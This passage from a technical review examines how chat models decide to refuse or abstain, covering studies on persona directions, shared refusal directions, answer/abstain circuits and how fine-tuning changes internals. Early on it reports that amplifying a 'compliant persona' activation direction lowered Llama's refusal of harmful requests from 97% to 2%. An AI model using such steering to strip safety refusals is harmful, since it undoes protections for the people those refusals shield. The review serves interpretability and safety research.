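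### Refusal also depends on the assistant's persona

Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% suggests that whether a base model refuses depends on the character whose reply it is predicting. Something similar may be true of chat models. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found a direction for a compliant persona in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by contrasting instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Strengthening this direction lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2%, and Qwen's from 69% to 32%.

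The persona direction was close to perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so the intervention did not simply cancel the refusal signal. The intervention did not turn every refusal into compliance. More than half of Llama's replies became incoherent or otherwise unusable, which suggests the change was large enough to disrupt the model in other ways.

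Zhong and Li argue that earlier layers compute a refusal signal and the persona then controls whether it affects the reply. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction in late layers restored Llama's refusals to 97%, while removing a random direction did not. But they got that figure by removing the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which just undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later, which gives the added direction some chance to affect the computation first, restored refusals to 86%. That result is better evidence for a late effect, but it still concerns an artificially strengthened persona and doesn't show that differences in persona explain which requests the models normally refuse.

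If persona does have this role in ordinary use, post-training could raise refusal rates just by making a careful assistant the default speaker, without changing how the model detects harm or connects it to refusal. A base model may already be able to predict that assistant's refusals, along with the replies of many less scrupulous characters. Making the assistant the usual choice would be a form of reweighting, even though the chat model would behave very differently. Researchers could test this by giving a base model prompts that describe different speakers and checking whether activation along the persona direction predicts which speakers refuse.

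### Do harm refusal and knowledge refusal share a direction?

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of refusal comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four matched requests. In each set, one request is about something fictional or unverifiable, and a similarly worded one is for something harmful or private. For example, both might be about how to find a phone number, one for a person who doesn't exist and the other for a real private individual. The other two are slightly altered versions that a model can properly answer.

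They tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a variant of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. For each kind of refusal $r$, they averaged the difference between the activations on the refused request and on its answerable version, at the last token of the prompt:

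$$d^{\,r} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h\!\left(x_i^{\,r,\text{refused}}\right) - h\!\left(x_i^{\,r,\text{answered}}\right)\right]$$

At the layer where they were most alike, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. This puts them 37 to 46 degrees apart, so they overlap a good deal but are clearly different. Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine similarity $c$ as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$.

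Son and colleagues then trained a probe on one kind of refusal and tested it on the other, where guessing would give 50%:

| Chat model | Similarity of the two directions | Accuracy of harm-refusal probe on knowledge refusals | Accuracy of knowledge-refusal probe on harm refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 85.9% | 58.6% |

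They suggest that harm refusal relies more on the shared part, while knowledge refusal relies more on a separate assessment of whether the model can answer. Alternatively, a probe may use whatever signal best separates its training examples. Chat models carry a strong signal for unfamiliar names, and many of the unanswerable requests refer to things that don't exist. A probe could classify these almost perfectly from unfamiliarity alone, but it would then work poorly on harmful requests about real people. Unanswerable requests about familiar people would help decide between the two explanations.

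According to Son and colleagues, the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and it grows sharply in the last few layers. Adding the part specific to one kind of refusal also changed the reason the model gave. However, the imbalance between the probes was already present in early layers, so some information about the reason seems to exist well before the model chooses its words, and the last layers may only express it.

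The choice of token position also limits what we can conclude from the overlap. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt reflect refusal more than harmfulness. A comparison there is likely to find whatever is common to declining, such as preparing to apologise, even if one detector responds to danger and the other to missing knowledge. Repeating the comparison at the last token of the user's instruction would show whether the detectors themselves also overlap.

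*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds partially shared directions for abstaining because of ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety. It changes a single part of each request to make the model abstain, which reduces the influence of unrelated wording. This agreement makes it less likely that the overlap Son and colleagues found comes from their templates.

Harm refusal and hallucination may also be connected. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, report that the attention heads that favour false answers in the chat version of Llama 3 8B overlap with those that favour refusing harmful requests. Strong steering towards truthful answers made the model comply with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that strengthening neurons associated with hallucination made their chat models more compliant.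 The groups defined hallucination differently. Mahmoud and colleagues used common misconceptions, while Gao and colleagues started from trivia questions that a model always got wrong. Neither result shows what happens when a model answers "I don't know".

These comparisons all use instruction-trained models, so they can't show whether the overlap existed before that training. Extra training on both kinds of refusal slightly reduced the similarity in all three of Son and colleagues' model families, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama, so this extra training did not create the overlap, though earlier post-training may have.

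The closest thing to evidence from before post-training comes from base LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests, but adding it to this model often made it claim that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Refusals based on harm and refusals based on inability may therefore begin as a single, loosely defined way of declining, which later training separates by reason. Researchers could test this by giving Son and colleagues' matched requests to a base model as part of a dialogue and measuring whether its two directions are closer together than the chat model's.

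## Is refusing the default in every chat model?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse a question unless it recognises the subject. Two studies from 2026 suggest that other chat models work differently. In one, a small Qwen model attempted nearly every question and refused only some of those about recent events. In the other, which covered ten models from five families, a tendency to answer built up in the earlier layers and a push towards abstaining came in later ones. The two studies' findings on Llama and Gemma also seem to conflict, but this is partly because the studies use different definitions of a default.

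### Separating recent facts from unknown ones

Researchers who need questions a model can't answer often ask about events after its training data ended. But if all the hard questions mention 2025, a probe that seems to detect ignorance may only be detecting the date. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions designed to avoid this problem. It has 143 questions about well-known older facts, 488 about events after the cutoff, and 153 about obscure older facts, which a small model will often get wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data. For example, Qwen3-1.7B named the wrong actor when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

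Kazei gave the questions to three chat models and used Qwen3-1.7B to label each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on older facts | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct on post-cutoff facts | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals among post-cutoff failures | 37.4% (147 of 393) | 55.2% (245 of 444) | 97.5% (475 of 487) |

Qwen gave wrong answers to 156 questions about older facts. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its cutoff, and nearly all opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei concludes that Qwen tries to answer by default and refuses when a question appears to be about recent events, the reverse of the account for Haiku.

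Even the count of 147 refusals may be too high. One of Qwen's most confident "refusals" is a false claim that the United States had no Attorney General as of February 2025, rather than an admission of ignorance. A Gemini model with web search graded the same replies more strictly and counted 38 of the 147 as wrong answers.

Llama refused nearly every post-cutoff question but was less consistent about older facts. Kazei's totals imply that it refused 500 questions in all, including 25 of the 57 older questions that it failed to answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to the other 32. So Llama is more inclined to refuse than Qwen, but when it lacks an older fact, it still guesses more often than it refuses.

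The models may also have differed in how much they knew about the "post-cutoff" events. Qwen answered almost a fifth of the questions about them correctly and Llama almost none, so Qwen's training data probably covered some of the events. A model that partly recognises a topic may be more likely to guess, as Haiku did about Andrej Karpathy's papers. This could explain some of the gap between the two models on recent events, but not why Qwen never refused a question about an obscure older fact.

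### What the hidden state adds to the question

Kazei trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. A probe can do well at this by picking up information that is plain from the question, such as the year it mentions. For comparison, Kazei therefore trained four classifiers that never saw the model's activations. One used the words of the question. The others used features such as its length and any year in it, with two of them adding its subject area and one of those also its difficulty category. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best of these classifiers:

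$$m = \text{acc}_{\text{probe}} - \max_b \text{acc}_b$$

Always predicting that Qwen would answer wrongly would be correct 73.2% of the time. The classifier that used only words reached 82.0%, and the probe reached 89.4%, so wording alone accounted for more than half of the probe's improvement over constant guessing. The probe beat the word classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen, 16.3 in Gemma and 2.2 in Llama, which refused so often that constant guessing left little room for improvement.

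Small margins call for caution because Kazei compared the probe at the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines. With randomly shuffled labels, a similar procedure still gave an average margin of 0.6 points. The Qwen and Gemma margins are well above that, so these models' activations contain information about an upcoming refusal that these simple classifiers could not get from the question.

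### Why forcing the first word gave the same result

To test whether the refusal direction has a causal effect, Kazei added it to Qwen's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind, with the length of the added vector given relative to the typical length of the residual-stream vector.

| Original reply | Outcome measured | Pushed away from refusal (1.2×) | No push | Pushed towards refusal (0.9×) |
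|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Correct answer | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing Qwen towards refusal nearly always changed the first word, but only 30% of the wrong answers became refusals. In the rest, Qwen typically opened with "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Pushing it equally far in random directions produced refusals at most 13% of the time. Pushing it away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing a refusal mostly led to a guess, as in Haiku, rather than revealing hidden knowledge.

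In a control experiment, Kazei left the activations unchanged and forced the reply to begin with "As", which produced refusals on 37% of the same questions. Forcing "No" produced refusals on 27%. Kazei takes the similarity to mean that the direction selects the first token and ordinary text generation produces the rest of the reply.

However, this result follows from Kazei applying the push after Qwen's last layer, where it could change only the probabilities for the next token. Later tokens depend on the earlier tokens and on what the layers computed from them, and the push altered neither. If steering and forcing produce the same first word, the rest of the reply must be the same too. The control therefore doesn't show whether Qwen computes the decision to refuse at that point or much earlier in the network. Kazei acknowledges that the experiment does not locate the components that compute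 the decision.

In Gemma, the push was applied at layer 19 of 26, so later layers could respond to it. A push about six times as long as the residual-stream vector turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes shorter than the vector turned 30% to 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions, too few for a clear result, and very strong pushes in either direction turned most of them into refusals.

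Kazei also looked for the features behind Qwen's refusals, using an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. One latent that promotes the word "as" was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers. Adding its direction made all 30 test replies open like a refusal. Since the SAE was trained on the base model, post-training probably didn't create the part of the mechanism that produces the opening word, but it may have connected this part to questions about recent events. However, a base model also predicts "as" in ordinary text, so the latent's presence doesn't show that base Qwen could refuse.

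The same dictionary contained no comparable latent for wrong answers. This fits the idea that the model produces a wrong answer through its usual answering process, without the right fact. The evidence is weak, though, because the dictionary captured only half of the variance in the chat model's activations.

### Did Llama's factuality training create a signal for correctness?

Kazei also trained probes to predict whether a reply would be correct. On PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, the probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 24.9 points for Llama but only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, the margins were 21.3 and 9.6. The larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of 5.8 on PopQA, so model size is unlikely to explain the gap between Llama and Qwen.

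Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%. Refusals counted as incorrect, so Llama's probe might only have been detecting refusals, but its margin on PopQA was still 20.8 points when Kazei removed them. Llama's probes also worked on question sets they had not been trained on, while the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse on average than always predicting the more common outcome.

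Kazei proposes that a likely cause is a stage in Llama 3's post-training, described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write factual questions about them, and sampled several answers to each. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generated a refusal to use as training data. The aim was for the model to "know what it knows", not to learn new facts. The explanation is plausible because a model trained this way needs some internal signal of whether it will answer correctly in order to refuse the right questions.

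There is little evidence for it, however. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but Kazei tested a 3-billion-parameter model from the later Llama 3.2 release. Meta may have used the same procedure for that model, although this is an assumption.

Kazei also states that the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar stage. This is wrong or at least overstated for Gemma, since Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), mentions post-training data that encourage refusals. Yet Gemma's correctness probe transferred worst of the three. If factuality training is responsible for Llama's signal, the cause must be something more specific than examples of refusal, and may be the selection of questions based on the model's own errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning for factuality as a standard part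 of post-training, which is another reason to doubt that its presence alone sets Llama apart.

A more basic problem is that Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining data and architecture as well as post-training, as Kazei acknowledges. Kazei ran the probes only on chat models, so the results don't rule out that the base version of Llama 3.2 3B already had a strong correctness signal. This is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that classifiers for wrong answers still worked above chance when transferred from chat models to base models.

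An easy first test would be to run the same probes on the base versions of Llama and Qwen. If base Llama already had a margin near 25 points, post-training could not have created the signal, though it could have taught the model to refuse in response to it. A more decisive experiment would post-train the same base model with and without the factuality stage, keeping everything else the same.

### Measuring the preference to answer

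Nguyen and colleagues studied how chat models arrive at the choice between answering and abstaining. They tested two models each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions had an answer and half did not. They came from three benchmarks:

- KUQ, whose unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems
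- SQuAD 2.0, in which a passage accompanies each question but sometimes doesn't contain the answer
- MuSiQue, which requires combining several documents and sometimes leaves out one that is needed.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, or logit. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as beginning an answer. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ on input $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of abstaining tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of answering tokens, the commit-abstain margin is

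$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

A positive margin means that the model's top answering token is more probable than its top abstaining token. On one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so its top answering token was about $e^{3.25} \approx 26$ times as probable as its top abstaining token, and the model answered.

The sign of the margin matched the model's complete reply in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. Still, the margin favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on roughly 30% of the answerable ones.

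### Finding the components behind the choice

Because every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions. Let $c_k(x)$ be the output of component $k$, and let $u_{c^*}$ and $u_{a^*}$ be the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of the top answering and abstaining tokens. Then

$$\Delta(x) \approx \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_{c^*}-u_{a^*})^{\top} c_k(x)$$

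where $\kappa(x)$ covers the remaining terms. To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each candidate by an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). With $y = 1$ for an answerable question and $y = 0$ for an unanswerable one, and leaving out a limit on the size of the gate parameters $g_k$, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_x (2y-1)\,\Delta(x) \;-\; \lambda\sum_k g_k$$

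over batches of $B$ questions. The first term favours gates that raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They first set the gates using this term alone. They then ran the optimisation once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes every gate open, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes every gate shut. A component that doesn't affect the task follows the pressure both times, while one that matters resists it.

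Components that stayed on despite the pressure to close counted as commitment-promoting, and those that stayed off despite the pressure to open counted as abstention-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues call these two groups together the commit-abstain circuit. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. In Llama 3.2 3B, it had 53 of about 700 components. Using only these components' contributions reproduced the sign of the margin in 88% of cases.

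### What removing the components did

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, nine of the ten models abstained less, though they should have abstained more if the labels were right. On average, 31.7% of questions switched from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 when random components were removed.

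They call this result counterintuitive and suggest that the components maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question. It is less surprising given how the method assigns the labels. A component's label depends mainly on whether it adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, whichever way it pushes. The second row below is their own example, and the first is invented:

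| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |

The component in the first row only pushes towards abstaining, and it does so on questions the model shouldn't answer. Removing it would make the model answer more of those questions, as happened in the experiment. The "commitment-promoting" group may therefore include much of the mechanism that detects unanswerable questions.

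The results for the abstention-promoting components are also mixed. On average, removing them switched 17.1% of questions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining, as their label implies. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for most of the difference. Across the other eight models, an average of 9.2% switched to answering and 9.5% to abstaining, and in four of the ten models more questions switched to abstaining than to answering. Some of the reported percentages must also be slightly off, because Llama 3.2 3B is listed as switching from abstaining to answering on 59.7% of questions, but it abstained on only about 54% before the removal.

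Strengthening the components gave results closer to what their labels suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the commitment-promoting group by up to 3, wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 21.0%, but answers to unanswerable questions rose from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstention-promoting group had roughly the reverse effect. The groups seem to influence whether the model answers or abstains, but "commitment" and "abstention" only roughly describe what their members do.

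### Does commitment really come first?

The main claim about the circuit is that commitment builds up early and abstention-promoting components counteract it late, often too weakly. Part of the evidence is that commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in the first 60% of the layers in all ten models. But in some models the two groups were close together. The abstention-promoting components were deeper on average by only 2% of the network's depth in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 14% in Llama 3.1 8B. The uncertainty about the labels also affects this comparison.

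The running total of the contributions is better evidence because it does not depend on the labels. It rose in favour of answering through the first 80% of the network, whether the model answered an unanswerable question or correctly abstained. The total then dropped sharply if the model abstained, but otherwise kept rising until about 90% of the depth and fell too late to change the outcome.

This measure covers only a component's direct effect on the scores of the two tokens. In a chain of features like Haiku's, the early features might have almost no direct effect on the output, so the running total would show the refusal only at the last step. The late drop therefore shows when the push to abstain reaches the output, but the model may have detected the problem much earlier.

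Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that the circuit's components together carry information that is lost when the model adds up their contributions. They trained a small classifier on these contributions to predict whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the model's own margin. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of each benchmark and could adjust its threshold, so some of the gain may come from a better cutoff rather than from the lost information.

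### Why Llama and Gemma seem to be in both groups

Kazei places Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku among models that refuse by default, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the commit-first pattern in the same version of Llama. A difference in what they measured can explain this. Kazei counted replies, while the commit-first pattern describes the order of contributions inside the network. Suppose Llama's early layers add 5 to the margin and its late layers subtract 7. The total is −2, so Llama refuses, although the margin favoured an answer for most of the computation.

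Llama 3.2 3B's replies are fairly consistent across the two studies, and the model is cautious in both. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, it preferred to abstain on 69% of unanswerable questions and 39% of answerable ones. The commit-first pattern also doesn't contradict the account of Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how the balance between answering and refusing changed from layer to layer.

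Question type also has a large effect. The table shows how often three of the smaller models made each kind of mistake:

| Model | Mistake | KUQ | SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Answered an unanswerable question | 36% | 51% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Abstained on an answerable question | 30% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Answered an unanswerable question | 53% | 60% | 10% |
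| Gemma 3 4B | Abstained on an answerable question | 12% | 17% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Answered an unanswerable question | 45% | 43% | 15% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Abstained on an answerable question | 26% | 28% | 27% |

Llama and Gemma would look like models that refuse by default if judged only by MuSiQue, and like models that guess if judged only by SQuAD. None of these benchmarks focuses on unfamiliar names, which trigger the refusal in Haiku. When a passage supplies all the names in a question, recognising them gives a model little evidence of whether the passage contains the answer.

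Some of the KUQ labels are also debatable. One question labeled unanswerable asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama answered that data sharing and patient engagement can, which should not really count as a hallucination.

The method of counting refusals matters less for Llama but could matter a lot for Qwen. The 17 abstaining tokens don't include "As", so the margin would count the usual opening of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals as the start of an answer. This probably didn't affect Nguyen and colleagues' results, because they tested the newer Qwen 3.5 models, whose first tokens matched their complete replies well. First tokens can also make an answer look like a refusal. In Kazei's study, all 12 of Llama's wrong answers to post-cutoff questions opened like refusals, for example with "I'm not aware of".

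For Gemma, the versions do differ, since Kazei used Gemma 2 and Nguyen and colleagues used Gemma 3. But Kazei's data don't clearly show that Gemma 2 2B refuses by default. That classification rests mainly on earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues. In Kazei's tests, the model refused just over half of the post-cutoff questions it failed, and at most five questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Che and Li found that it refused about a third of questions about unknown entities from Wikidata, the database that PopQA also draws on. The choice of entities, question wording and grading method could all contribute to this difference. Because results vary this much for a single model, it makes little sense to assign one default to a whole family.

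Models could have different defaults and still share most of the mechanism. In the invented sum for Haiku, the conversation format contributes 3, which exceeds the threshold of 2 by itself. In Qwen3-1.7B, the format might contribute 0 and a recent date might contribute 3, so the model would refuse questions about 2025 but guess at obscure facts from 1968. Changing the strength of one or two inputs would be enough to switch the default. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. This is plausible, since developers can train a model directly on examples of refusal, but neither study compared a chat model with its base model.

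A better way to identify a model's default would be to remove its recognition signal on questions it normally answers correctly. If Llama then refused and Qwen guessed, the two models would differ in the way Kazei proposes. The test would need questions without recent dates, which might make Qwen refuse for a different reason.

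## What changes inside a model as it is trained to refuse?

Comparing a chat model with its base model shows their differences, but not which part of the training caused them. Researchers who do the training themselves can hold everything else fixed and examine the model's internals before and after. Most controlled studies of this kind found that fine-tuning kept an existing mechanism and strengthened it or added to it, but these studies trained models on tasks such as counting and arithmetic, not refusal. There is less evidence on refusal training, because the broadest comparison of training methods measured the trained models' replies but not their activations.

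### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or only changes how it uses old ones. They mostly used small transformers and artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often the letters a, b and c occur in a string and to do other counting and indexing tasks, then fine-tuned it to count only b.

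In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model that could already count a's could find the number of b's by adding 1. This shortcut gives the correct answer, 5, for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and nine b's. Testing the model on strings that break the pattern therefore shows whether it counts the b's or uses the shortcut.

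If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is what fine-tuning adds, the model computes

$$x \mapsto g(f(x))$$

Here $f$ counts a's and $g$, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, adds 1. Models that had rarely practised counting b's in pretraining did well only on strings where the shortcut held. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A probe could still read the number of a's from its middle layers.

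Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count a. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely counted b took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (which scales the size of each weight update). The faster recovery is good evidence that the retrained models had kept the ability to count a even when they no longer showed it.

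A wrapper doesn't fit any of the three hypotheses exactly. The old ability remains, as under repurposing, but the few neurons that compute $g$ do something new. A wrapper can also build on the wrong ability. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, may have learned to refuse in response to recent dates rather than to its own ignorance.

The result also depends on the learning rate. The researchers used rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining. At the higher rate, the probe lost some accuracy in models that had rarely been trained to count b. The finding may therefore apply better to light fine-tuning than to the massive post-training that Hassid and colleagues describe.

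Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on models that wrote simple English stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, but probes could still detect twists from their activations. When they trained the models to write twists again, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

The stories are weaker evidence. Two of the fine-tuned models and a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining each started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the rates were 44% and 56% for the fine-tuned models and 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the fine-tuned models wrote only two and four more stories with twists than the control did. Some of the other fine-tuned models had never stopped writing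 twists, and one still included them in 69% of its stories.

Models refuse in ordinary language, so results from counting tasks may not carry over to refusal. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) similarly describes its subject, the effect of DPO on toxic text, as a more realistic setting than synthetic tasks.

### A stronger circuit or a larger one?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-7B, a full-sized language model, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and the model had to say what one box contained. This task, which the researchers call entity tracking, tests whether a model can use information in the prompt rather than whether it recognises a name from pretraining.

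To find the circuit, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from a scrambled prompt. If $p_{\text{org}}$ is the original probability of the right object and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the probability after the replacement, the score for that connection is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

A strongly negative score means the connection matters. This led the researchers to 72 attention heads in four groups. The first three groups pass along the position of the requested box's entry in the list, and the last group uses that position to attend to the right object.

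They then tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the output of all other heads with an average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Users' conversations with a chatbot | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% |

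Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism rather than replacing it, but their results support this for only part of the improvement. Arithmetic training raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but accuracy with just the original circuit of 72 heads rose by only 6 or 7. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic-trained models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

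The extra heads also exist in Llama-7B, but the search did not identify them as important for this task in that model. Fine-tuning may have given them a new function, which would be closer to repurposing than to reweighting. The experiment could also have missed changes outside the attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs intact when they isolated the circuit.

They also copied activations from the circuit in the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which improved Llama-7B's performance. The original model could therefore already use the stronger signal that fine-tuning produced. A similar experiment on refusal would be to copy the activations of can't-answer features from a chat model into its base model and check whether the base model then says it doesn't know.

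### Training models to refuse when an image lacks the answer

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three models that answer questions about images, two from the InternVL3 family and one from Qwen. They tested them on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Some lacked context or described something too vaguely, some rested on a false premise, and others were subjective or philosophical.

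The starting models already answered in a chat format, so this is not a comparison of base models with chat models. Suresh and colleagues trained separate versions of each model with four methods, using a set of 10,000 examples. Two were SFT and DPO. ORPO combines supervised training with a preference term, and SimPO is a preference method that, unlike DPO, does not compare the model with its starting version. Another language model classified the replies and marked those that contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. The table gives results without any instruction to refuse:

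| Training method | InternVL3-2B: refused | InternVL3-2B: mixed reply | InternVL3-8B: refused | InternVL3-8B: mixed reply | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: refused | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: mixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 17.1% | 94.9% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 33.2% | 87.3% | 13.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
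| SimPO | 20.0% | 2.8% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 2.6% |

SFT and ORPO made refusal the usual response in every model, and SimPO changed little. DPO had a small effect on InternVL3-8B but a very large one on Qwen, so knowing the training method isn't enough to predict how much refusals will increase.

Even before training, the models could refuse many of these questions if asked to. Suresh and colleagues added an instruction to refuse when the image did not contain enough evidence. Putting it before the question raised the untrained InternVL3-2B's refusal rate to 40.9%, about the same as after DPO without the instruction. In InternVL3-8B, the instruction raised the rate to 65.4%, more than twice the rate after DPO. Training may therefore have partly made the models refuse without being told to.

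The mixed replies suggest that training sometimes taught a model to use refusal phrases without stopping it from answering. This could happen if SFT added a way of refusing but left the usual answering process intact, much like one of Jain and colleagues' wrappers. But the replies alone don't show what happened inside the model.

### Better detection or a lower threshold?

After training, a model may be better at recognising missing evidence, or it may just need less reason to refuse. None of the trained versions refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But these requests are easy to tell apart from the test questions. A harder test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar one that is answerable from the image.

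The effect on subjective and philosophical questions is especially large. Before SFT, InternVL3-8B refused only 2.6% of them. After SFT, it answered just 87 of all 900 test questions, so it must have refused at least 218 of the 305 subjective ones, or 71%. This could suggest that SFT gave the model a new reason to refuse.

In Wang and colleagues' approximation, however, a lower threshold could produce much the same result by raising the log-odds of refusal equally on every question. Adding 4.9 to the log-odds for each category in the untrained InternVL3-8B gives these rates:

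| Type of question | Number of questions | Refused before training | Predicted after lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 222 | 45.0% | 99% |
| False premise | 188 | 62.8% | 99.6% |
| Subjective or philosophical | 305 | 2.6% | 78% |
| Vague description | 185 | 7.0% | 91% |

The predicted total is 90.4%, almost exactly the 90.3% that Suresh and colleagues observed after SFT, because 4.9 was chosen to match the observed total. The agreement therefore shows only that the overall refusal rate is compatible with a simple change in threshold. Comparing these predictions with the trained model's refusal rate in each category would test that explanation.

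### What the activations show

Suresh and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each untrained model from 5,000 examples. The refused and answered questions had similar mixes of question types. They then added the direction at the last token of the prompt and at each token of the reply.

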